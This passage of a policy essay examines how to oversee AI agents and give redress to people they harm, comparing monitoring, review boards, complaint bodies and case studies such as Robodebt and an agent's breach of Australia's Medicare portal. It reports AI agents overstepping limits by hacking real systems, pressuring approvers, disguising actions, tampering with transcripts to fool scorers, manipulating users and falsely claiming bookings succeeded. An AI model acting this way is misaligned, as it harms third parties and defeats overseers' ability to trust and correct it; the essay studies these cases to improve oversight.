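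Reviewers can test for flattery without asking users, for example by giving an agent the same facts twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and checking whether its advice changes. Monitoring software could look for similar patterns in real conversations. Redress is much harder when the user doesn't think she has lost anything. Such cases will probably reach a court only when the damage becomes obvious to her or her family.

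### Outsiders and permissions

Harm to outsiders gets a middling rating in every column because the outcome depends heavily on what the outsider can see. Hugging Face had software that flagged the intrusion and staff who could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, but most outsiders have neither. Many complaints procedures are also open only to a company's customers, so an ombudsman can hear about this kind of harm only by accepting complaints from people who never used the agent.

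Such harm can go unnoticed for a long time, and an organisation that doesn't know it has lost data can't warn the people the data describes. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that the earliest incident in which Claude models broke into a company happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, but it was still trying to reach one of them when IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* appeared.

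Incident reports helped here by prompting another company to search its own records. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and the timing strongly suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. Anthropic found the three incidents only after going through about 141,000 test runs, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. The Casar letter argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. That may be too harsh, since the company could have carried out the same review later.

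Public registers can spread such lessons further. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records the misconfigured tests and Anthropic's response. Other developers can use an entry like this to check their own tests for the same fault, but it comes too late to prevent harm to the original victims.

Monitoring is well suited to detecting agents that exceed their permissions, because software can compare every action with a written list of what the agent may do. Customers would seldom see an agent read a file it wasn't permitted to open, so complaints and lawsuits will catch few such cases. A review board that samples decisions will usually miss them too, because they are rare.

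But this kind of monitoring can catch only what the list covers. According to ABC News, Anthropic had told the model that sent the false tip not to buy anything, open accounts, log in anywhere, give personal details or send anything destructive. The company admitted that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Software that checked the tip against those rules might well have let it through, although any person would have seen that making up a murder tip was wrong.

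Review boards are more useful for explaining a breach of permissions than for finding one. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Most were extremely long, so the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents under review had disguised some of their actions, though METR saw only small-scale examples. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace the causes back to training and check whether the planned fixes address them, which could take weeks or months.

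### The limits of live supervision

A person who approves each action in advance could in principle have stopped the false tip. Many companies rely on such live supervision, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that it wears down the people who do it. An agent produces reasoning, plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that users stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. And the longer people rely on the agent, the more they lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes, an effect the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

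Expertise doesn't fully protect supervisors from trusting an agent too much. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses, and deployers to rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper draws on other people's research, including decades of work on older kinds of automation. It gives good reasons to expect supervisors to miss things, but doesn't estimate how many harmful actions they miss.

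Live supervision can still be worthwhile where decisions are few and simple. If the retailer had staff approve all 20,000 monthly refusals at two minutes each, they would need about 667 hours, or four full-time employees. Nineteen of every 20 refusals would be correct, so staff would soon approve them out of habit. But even if they missed half of the 1,000 errors, they would spare 500 customers a month from a wrongful refusal.

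It works less well for agents that take many small steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If she approves every reply, she loses the benefit of having an agent. If she only looks at overall patterns, she may learn of a harm too late to prevent it. They propose that she first set out rules, values and conditions for when the agent should consult her, then review the logs and refine the rules. The main weakness of this approach, as the false tip shows, is that people forget to write down rules they have never needed before. Baum and colleagues include such failures of specification in their list of what can go wrong.

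Supervisors may also face pressure from the agent. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to pressure a human approver while carrying out a task nobody had authorized. The institute ran these tests in a laboratory with reduced safeguards, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

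After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to let the test continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. The new rule would reverse that default, at least if the alert counted as severe. This should help when staff are tired or unsure, although frequent false alarms would tempt them to dismiss alerts too quickly.

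### Agents that behave differently when tested

Agents under test sometimes reason about how evaluators will judge them. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR analysed showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and in every case METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer. This makes a clean test record less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the agents would behave differently in ordinary use.

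An agent can also mistake the real world for a test. In the tests that led to the three break-ins, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was wrong because of a misunderstanding with a partner, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. According to IntelliNews, an internal research model stopped when it saw signs that its targets were real, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that the system was real.

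The best way to detect whether an agent behaves differently in tests is to compare its test results with its results in ordinary use. Suppose reviewers find 2 wrongful refusals in 2,000 test requests and 10 in 2,000 real ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, which is good reason to investigate. They might find that real requests are just messier than test requests. If the agent is behaving better because it suspects a test, nobody has a dependable fix, which is why the table entry is "in part".

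Complaints have an advantage here because they come from real use. A refused customer describes what the agent did when it had no particular reason to suspect a test, and the retailer can add similar requests to its next tests. Neither the customer nor a court is likely to discover that the agent passed an earlier test by behaving differently, but she can recover her $80 without knowing that.

### Bias that shows only in totals

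Some failures don't show up in any single case, even under careful review. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and the hiring agent passes 22% of the men and 18% of the women. At the men's rate, another 200 women would have passed. A rejected woman has no reason to suspect anything, because the agent also rejected 78% of the men.

iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected older applicants, so reapplying with a later birth date exposed it. A similar test would usually reveal nothing here, because a woman who reapplied under a man's name would usually get the same answer as before.

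A sample large enough to find wrongful refunds may be too small to detect sex bias in hiring. Reviewers who compared 300 men with 300 women would have only about a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If they compared all 10,000 applicants, they would almost certainly find one. Monitoring and review boards can therefore detect such bias if they have the full records and know each applicant's sex, which the employer may not have recorded.

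Once someone finds the pattern, the employer can change the agent, and a court can hear a claim on behalf of the whole group. Individual redress is harder because nobody can tell which 200 of the 4,100 rejected women would have passed. An ombudsman who examined one woman's complaint might honestly conclude that the agent had treated her acceptably.

### Faults between agents

Agents can also fail together even when each one appears to follow its instructions. Suppose the refund agent pays only after a warehouse agent confirms that a parcel has arrived, and the warehouse agent confirms arrivals only after the refund agent has approved the return. The customer waits indefinitely while both agents log the return as "pending". She can detect the problem and complain, but the retailer's complaints desk may refund her without finding out why the two agents are stuck.

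In a more serious example, from the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run code on the company's systems because it recognised that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part. METR also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which would make little sense to someone who read only one agent's record.

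METR could reconstruct this because OpenAI ran all the agents and gave it both the messages and the transcripts. Commercial agents will often belong to different companies. If a logistics firm runs the warehouse agent, the retailer can monitor and correct only its own agent's part in the problem. Incident reports from both companies might reveal the connection if they went to the same place, and a review board with the power to obtain both companies' logs could find it. A customer who went to court would have to work out which company to sue, and each company could show that its own agent had followed the rules.

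## What goes wrong when one body does both tasks

A combined body, which both supervises systems and decides individual complaints, could do a lot for a customer whose refund is stuck between two companies' agents. It could get both sets of logs, order a correction and award her the $80. Such bodies already exist in the EU, where each country has at least one data protection authority. These authorities enforce the GDPR by investigating on their own initiative, and they also have to handle every complaint they receive.

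Experience with bodies that do both tasks suggests four ways the arrangement can fail. Complaints can take up the time meant for supervision, and officials may have to judge systems they have already accepted. Staff can treat a fault as fixed once the complaint about it is closed. And a company that uses customer satisfaction both to handle grievances and to train its agent can teach the agent to prevent complaints instead of harm. Most of the evidence comes from privacy, finance and chatbots, because few institutions have yet handled many complaints about AI agents.

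### Complaints crowd out supervision

The most detailed evidence comes from *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Between June 2022 and June 2023, the agency interviewed 70 staff of data protection authorities in all 27 EU countries. At each authority, it usually spoke to the head, an official responsible for cooperation, and one who dealt with complaints, investigations or sanctions.

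Many of the people FRA interviewed said their authority put complaints ahead of its other duties, such as advising lawmakers and informing the public. Some said their authority couldn't open investigations on its own initiative at all. Most interviewees worried that complaints were taking resources from such investigations. "We are dealing with trees, instead of the forest," one said. They thought these investigations arguably mattered more to the wider public because they can reveal violations nobody knows to complain about.

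The GDPR helps to explain why authorities put complaints ahead of investigations they start themselves. An authority must investigate each complaint "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant the outcome within a reasonable time. If it's slow, the complainant can go to court, and FRA found that such challenges were becoming more common and were expensive to defend. Nobody sues an authority for failing to start an investigation of its own, so even a manager who thinks the investigation is more important has good reason to answer the complaint first.

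FRA didn't fact-check what interviewees said or count how many investigations each authority opened, and staff have an interest in saying they need more money. FRA also notes that authorities had launched a significant number of own-initiative investigations despite these pressures. The interviews are good evidence that handling complaints takes resources away from supervision, but not of how much supervision is lost.

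Since then, the number of complaints has risen sharply. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, while its funding rose by about €1 million to €29.12 million. Cases can be requests for advice as well as complaints. The Commission received 4,426 more cases than it concluded, compared with 581 more the year before, and responses slowed.

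Complaints that grow faster than the budget could quickly eliminate supervision. Suppose an authority has 100 staff, 80 of whom handle complaints and 20 of whom run their own investigations. If complaints rise by 45% and each takes as long as before, the authority needs 116 people for complaints alone. A budget increase of 4%, roughly what the Irish authority received, pays for four more. Even if the authority moved all 20 investigators to complaints, it would be 12 people short.

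The Irish authority instead let the queue grow while it continued its large inquiries. It concluded four in 2025 and announced three new ones, including one into X's use of personal data to train an AI model. The people waiting for an answer seem to have borne much of the burden.

### AI makes complaints cheaper to write

Several other authorities reported similar increases for 2025. Complaints and tips to the Dutch authority rose by 75% to more than 13,500 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year*). Complaints rose by 61% to almost 13,000 in Poland (Gontarek, 2026, *UODO*) and by 40% in Luxembourg (Tageblatt, 2026, *Zahl der Beschwerden bei Datenschutzkommission stark angestiegen*). Authorities suspected that AI tools were partly responsible and planned to discuss the problem jointly (Coin-Deleau, 2026, *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven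 GDPR complaints*).

The table shows four bodies that have given an explanation for the increase. The Irish figure is for cases. The figures for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, come from Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The American total for 2025 comes from the CFPB's annual report (2026), and the 2024 total from Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

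| Body | 2024 | 2025 | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 2,264 | 3,490 | Partly AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | 11,091 | 16,160 | Many complainants used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of documents |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 555 | 2,725 | Growing use of automated and AI tools |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | About 3.2 million | More than 6.6 million | Misuse by credit repair companies and others |

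The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions and can also open "strategic" inquiries into wider problems. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, complaints rose by 54% but inquiries rose by only 19%. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%, often because the person hadn't first contacted the institution concerned, and sometimes because AI had named an institution that wasn't responsible. The office said that sorting the complaints had significantly strained its resources. It opened one strategic inquiry during the year, but one year's count is too small to show that complaints displaced other strategic inquiries.

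The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments of complaints. The sample was early and small, so the true share could be quite different. AI made some replies clearer, but others cited laws or earlier decisions that don't exist, and staff had to check them. Professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of an award, sometimes sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. The service also found that heavy use of AI could harden people's positions, so that more cases went to an ombudsman for a final decision.

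In the same document, the Financial Ombudsman Service said it was receiving very few complaints about financial firms' own use of AI. A combined body could therefore receive many more complaints because of AI without learning much more about how AI agents fail.

But making it easier to complain could also help the people whom an agent harms. Of the refund agent's 1,000 victims each month, 270 know that the agent was wrong but don't complain. If a chatbot could write the letter in a minute and all of them sent one, the number of complaints would rise from 30 to 300. The retailer would pay ten times as many of the people it owes, and a supervisor would have ten times as many examples of the fault. However, those 300 letters would be hard to find among many others that were mistaken, misdirected or invented.

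Some bodies have found simple ways to do this. In October 2025, the European Ombudsman stopped registering emailed complaints and began directing people to an online form that guides them through what a valid complaint needs. The share of complaints outside its remit fell from about 67% to 47%. Irish data protection commissioners have asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). FRA also describes authorities that investigate similar complaints together. This would suit complaints about agents well, because one fault tends to produce many similar cases.

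Stricter filters can exclude people with valid complaints. The CFPB has changed its process to focus on complaints that need a substantive response, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, objected that nothing in the law that created the CFPB requires consumers to contact a credit bureau before complaining. Wu called the change an apparent attempt "to stifle complaints".

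The EU AI Act partly avoids the problem because it requires an authority to take a complaint into account but not to decide the complainant's own case. This protects supervisors' time, but complainants get less redress.

### A supervisor that judges its own approval

Suppose a regulator examines the hiring agent before an employer uses it and allows it to mark applicants down for living far from the office. A rejected applicant then complains to the same regulator that this is unfair. To decide in her favour, the regulator would have to admit that it was wrong to allow this. It might do so, but she has good reason to doubt that it will consider her case with an open mind.

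The conflict is serious when a complaint challenges something the regulator approved. It is milder when the complaint is about a simple mistake, because approving an agent never implied that all its decisions would be right.

Data protection authorities already face this conflict. Some told FRA that they would like to give companies clear advice about particular systems but stick to general guidance, because they might later have to judge a complaint about a company that had followed their advice. This protects the complainant but weakens prevention, because a company that wants to know whether its agent is lawful gets only general guidance when specific advice might have prevented harm.

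Ireland's Data Protection Commission engages with companies more closely. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of supervising AI, including its recommendations to companies. The Commission says this work has significantly improved compliance, and it expects more cases involving AI agents, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Different deputy commissioners run supervision and complaint handling, which should reduce the conflict but can't remove it entirely, because the same commissioners oversee both.

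### Whether the Financial Ombudsman acts as a regulator

A complaints body can also end up supervising an industry by making general rules through single cases. British banks have long accused the Financial Ombudsman Service of this. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) writes the rules for firms, while the ombudsman decides each complaint by what is "fair and reasonable", a test set by the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The ombudsman must consider the FCA's rules but can still find against a firm that followed them. Since firms expect it to treat similar complaints alike, one decision can change how a whole industry behaves without the consultation that a new FCA rule would need.

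Banks had sold payment protection insurance to many people who didn't need it or couldn't claim on it. In 2011, the British Bankers' Association argued in court that the regulator and the ombudsman couldn't hold banks to broad principles where specific rules already covered the sale. The High Court disagreed, and banks went on to pay tens of billions of pounds in compensation.

In a more recent example, the ombudsman published decisions in January 2024 upholding two complaints about commission that car-loan lenders had paid to dealers. The FCA opened a review of the market the same month, and later proposed a compensation scheme for the whole industry. Lenders could see this as an ombudsman setting policy for millions of loans through two cases. It also looks a lot like complaint-led supervision that worked, because the two complaints helped expose a practice that affected many people who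 had never complained.

The Treasury accepted much of the firms' criticism in a review published in July 2025. It proposed that:

- a firm that complied with the relevant FCA rules should count as having acted fairly and reasonably
- the ombudsman should ask the FCA for its view when the meaning of a rule is unclear
- the FCA should take the lead on problems that affect many customers

The fair and reasonable test is in an Act of Parliament, so the government needs new legislation to change it. In February 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service still described its task as resolving complaints by what is fair and reasonable.

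The Treasury's approach would make decisions more predictable, but it depends on the regulator having written adequate rules. That is a bigger problem for AI agents than for car loans. If a shop extends a customer's returns period in person and no rule covers how its AI agent should treat her, the shop could follow every rule and still owe her $80. Asking the regulator would help only if it answered quickly. But an ombudsman who decided such questions alone could use a case about one refund agent to set the standard for every refund agent in the country.

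### Closing a case without fixing the fault

A phone call from an official is often enough to settle a complaint. One data protection official told FRA that this was "not formalistic, but it is effective", and some interviewees recommended settlements because they give the complainant a remedy sooner. Settlements do help the complainant, but if an official phones the retailer and gets one customer a refund, the retailer's AI agent will refuse the next customer for the same reason, and that customer will have no finding to rely on.

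Managers can easily miss this because their statistics improve with every settlement. If the retailer pays all 30 complainants within a week, the combined body can accurately report 30 cases closed, 30 customers paid and no delays, even if nobody has corrected the agent.

Complaints about credit reports in the United States show how little can be learned from response rates. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026) reports that companies responded on time to more than 99% of the complaints they received through the CFPB that year. Yet complaints have roughly doubled each year, and 88% of the 2025 complaints were about credit or consumer reporting. The CFPB (2025) found that complaints about the three largest credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, had grown by almost 3,000% since January 2020.

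The growth in complaints doesn't prove that the credit bureaus left their faults in place. The CFPB blames much of the recent growth on people who misuse the process, and complaining has also become easier. The response rate is consistent with the bureaus having fixed their faults or left them in place, so it is a poor measure of improvement.

Automation can make the problem worse. Credit bureaus' software sometimes rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, which can affect people who used ChatGPT to write theirs, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. If 30 customers of the retailer asked the same chatbot to complain about the same extended returns period, their letters would probably look alike. A filter for duplicates could then discard the best evidence that the same fault had affected them all.

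A combined body could reduce this risk by opening two files for each complaint that reveals a possible fault, one for the customer and one for the agent. It would close the customer's file when the retailer paid her, but keep the agent's file open until someone had checked new decisions. If the refund agent still wrongly refused one request in 200, a random check of 600 decisions would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongful refusal.

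Ireland's Data Protection Commission does something similar when it issues a reprimand. A prison service employee complained that the service had used security cameras to monitor them for a disciplinary case. The Commission found that the service had broken the law and reprimanded it. The reprimand stays on the public record and counts towards any tougher action in future. If the complaint had been settled quietly, the Commission would have had less to rely on in a later case.

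### Training an agent on satisfied users

A company can also be a combined body in a looser sense, since it hears its customers' grievances and decides how its agent should change. If it uses the same satisfaction scores for both tasks, the agent may learn that a customer who doesn't complain is as good as one who got what she was owed.

If the retailer trained its refund agent to minimise complaints, the agent would earn the same reward for talking customers out of complaining as for correcting its errors. It could earn even more by learning who is likely to complain. If it paid the 30 customers who complain each month and refused the other 970, complaints would fall to zero, and the retailer would still keep $77,600 a month that it owed.

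OpenAI had a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, though this was a chatbot in public use rather than an agent under test. OpenAI released an update in late April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

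In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI didn't isolate the ratings' contribution.

OpenAI's checks before release had some of the same weakness. The new model did well on standard evaluations. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it, and their approval helped to hide the sycophancy that earlier approval from users had helped to cause. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

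Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced a more extreme version the year before, in experiments for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by another model. The conversations covered therapy-style support, booking help, advice about risky habits and political questions. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. In the booking tests, for example, a model learned to tell users it had made a booking when the booking had failed. A user who believes this gives a high rating at once and discovers the truth only when she arrives.

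In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, worked in some cases but in others produced subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the manipulation.

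The experiments used simulated users, some of them designed to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what training on feedback can produce, but not how often commercial training produces it. Companies also combine ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern with less contrived goals. El and Zou trained small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The audiences were again simulated, but studies of real users' ratings suggest the same pattern.

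The retailer could avoid most of this by rewarding the agent for decisions that a reviewer has checked against the returns policy. It could still use complaints to choose which decisions to check. A complaint would then count against the agent only if the agent had been wrong, and the agent would not be rewarded for keeping a customer from complaining.

### How much of this is underfunding

Defenders of combined bodies can reply that many of these problems come from a lack of money, and they have a good case on crowding out. In 2023, 20 data protection authorities considered their funding insufficient, and FRA recommends giving them more resources, not taking complaints away. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describes complaints more than doubling while the Trump administration was trying to fire nearly all the agency's staff and a backlog of 16,000 complaints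 had reportedly built up. Almost any institution would struggle in those conditions, whether or not it combined both tasks.

A lack of funding explains less of the other problems. OpenAI, for example, wasn't short of money when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. A better-funded regulator would still have to judge systems it had accepted, and more caseworkers could close more cases without correcting anything.

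The evidence is mixed even on crowding out. Staff told FRA that they couldn't carry out all their tasks, even at authorities whose budgets had grown significantly. At two authorities, legal officers said they lacked the resources to open certain investigations, but their managers thought they had enough. That disagreement suggests priorities matter as well as budgets.

Better evidence could separate the two explanations:

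| Comparison | If underfunding is the cause | If the combined design is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A combined body's budget grows faster than its complaints | It opens more investigations of its own | Complaint work absorbs most of the new money |
| A separate supervisor has equally tight funding per system supervised | It also opens few investigations | It opens more than the combined body |
| Outsiders re-decide complaints about systems the body had accepted, with the same time per case | They reach similar results | They uphold more complaints |

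Researchers could use the 2025 surge to make the first comparison, because complaints rose by very different amounts in different countries for reasons largely outside the authorities' control. They would need to know how many staff hours each authority spent on complaints and on its own investigations before and after the surge. They would also need to compare authorities that reserve staff for investigations with those that don't.

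Denmark's authority offers some support for the underfunding explanation. It reorganised its work and cut case processing times from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. FRA reports that this freed staff for preventive work. But FRA's examples are advice and public awareness, so they don't show whether the authority also opened more investigations of its own.

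## What goes wrong when the two tasks are kept apart

Putting oversight and redress in separate institutions avoids most of these conflicts, but each institution may then know only part of what went wrong. In Australia, a tribunal repeatedly cancelled the same kind of debt while the software kept issuing new ones, and a company that found a break-in while reviewing its agents' records left the victim unaware of it for weeks.

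### Robodebt

Robodebt was a government scheme that, from 2015 to 2019, demanded money back from welfare recipients who had supposedly understated their earnings. Its software was much simpler than an AI agent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, devoted part of its report to the checks that failed to stop it.

Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The software divided the year's pay by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

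Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for the other six and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit were A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (simplified figures), the software would calculate that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this would produce a debt of A$5,850, although she owed nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have casual work or claim for only part of the year.

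Officials had used tax data and averaging before, as BTW Media notes. Under Robodebt, they did so on a much larger scale and expected recipients to enter their old pay details online. Anyone who couldn't find payslips from several years earlier could end up with a debt based on the average. The plan covered 866,857 cases, according to passages of the Commission's report on Self-Employed Australia's website.

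Officials knew of a legal problem before the scheme began. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services warned the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, that the law might need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't disclose the plan to use averaging, and the legal magazine LSJ reports that the Commission found the proposal misleading.

### Why the tribunal's rulings didn't stop the scheme

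Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Terry Carney, who had worked there for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the government couldn't enforce these debts, according to The New Daily (2023). He found that averaging was too weak as evidence and that recipients didn't have to produce payslips to disprove a debt.

The rulings gave redress to the people who appealed, but each applied to only one person's debt. The Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning", according to the Commission's report, as quoted by The Canberra Times. The department continued to average everyone else's income.

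Other recipients had little chance of learning about the rulings. The tribunal's first tier, where these appeals began, sat in private and didn't normally publish its decisions. If the department had appealed to the second tier, the cases would have become public. Carney said the department usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, but it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful, so each loss cost it only the debt in that case.

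The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that she hadn't read a key ruling from 2017. She said, in testimony reported by The New Daily (2023), that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The branch had other work, but somebody could at least have sorted the decisions by the reason the department lost.

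The Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate a department without waiting for a complaint, and the inquiry it opened in early 2017 might have connected the cases. The Department of Social Services told the Ombudsman it was satisfied that the system was lawful, although its own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be. The Ombudsman's report that April recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but didn't settle whether averaging was lawful. The government cited the report to defend the scheme.

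The Royal Commission later found that officials had tried to mislead the Ombudsman. It also described, in passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal foundation.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021, a judge of the same court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and had to pay it back. Refunds couldn't repair all the harm, and the Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives while facing these debts.

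Robodebt is strong evidence that correct decisions in individual cases don't necessarily correct a system, but weaker evidence against separating oversight from redress. The department already had the legal warning and the rulings, so sending them again would have changed little. The tribunal needed a way to bring the pattern to someone outside the department who could suspend the scheme. A combined body that relied on the department for information might have been misled just as the Ombudsman was.

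The Commission recommended a system for finding tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to departments' attention. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of its recommendations, at least in principle. In October 2024, the government replaced the tribunal with a new one that can send cases with wider implications to a special panel.

### The Medicare portal

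In the second Australian failure, OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent couldn't get non-public data from a health institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare scheme and retrieved public and non-public files.

The agent was being tested and was not in commercial use. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation". The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

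Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how slowly the news spread. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after searching billions of old runs | 54 |
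| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach to tell the agency. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours would have cut 26 days from that wait. It wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the incident, or the nine days the news took to move through the Australian government. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but the email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

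If the agency had known about the breach, it could have looked for the weakness and closed it much earlier. No member of the public is known to have lost anything. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had accessed patients' records, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was a "clear indication" that it hadn't obtained personal details. If it had obtained them, patients would have gone nearly three months without a warning.

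Google was also slow to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

### What the Australian review covered

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the Medicare incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered what companies must report, how agencies share information, whether penalties are adequate and how to strengthen government networks. They did not cover who should tell the people affected by an incident, or who should compensate them.

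On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Three of them matter most here, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026):

- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety incidents such as misaligned behaviour and hacking by agents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for companies that disclose them.
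- Recommendation 8 is to consider new criminal penalties, possibly including an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model.

Accepting these recommendations mostly commits the government to considering action, and none of them sets a date for a reporting rule. Albanese went further in public, promising "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Companies might have to notify the government of incidents quickly, but that wouldn't help a person whose records an agent had copied unless the government then told her.

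### What protected investigations cost victims

Recommendation 4 would create rules for AI similar to Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. The recommendation has the same aim as aviation's confidential reporting system and the same drawback, which is that the protected information may be exactly what a victim needs.

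Robodebt shows how much public evidence can be worth to victims. In 2020, before the Royal Commission, the government settled a class action by agreeing to pay A$112 million on top of the refunds. The Commission then published evidence of what officials had known, and the victims' lawyers used it to challenge the settlement. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Other pressures may have contributed to the second settlement, so the extra money isn't an exact measure of what the evidence was worth. But a confidential inquiry would have left the victims with a much weaker case, however much it taught the department.

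Victims of AI agents may struggle to find out what went wrong. The Australian government published the Medicare review's recommendations but not its findings. Much of the timeline became public only because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents, and most victims don't have that kind of help.

### Finding the right body

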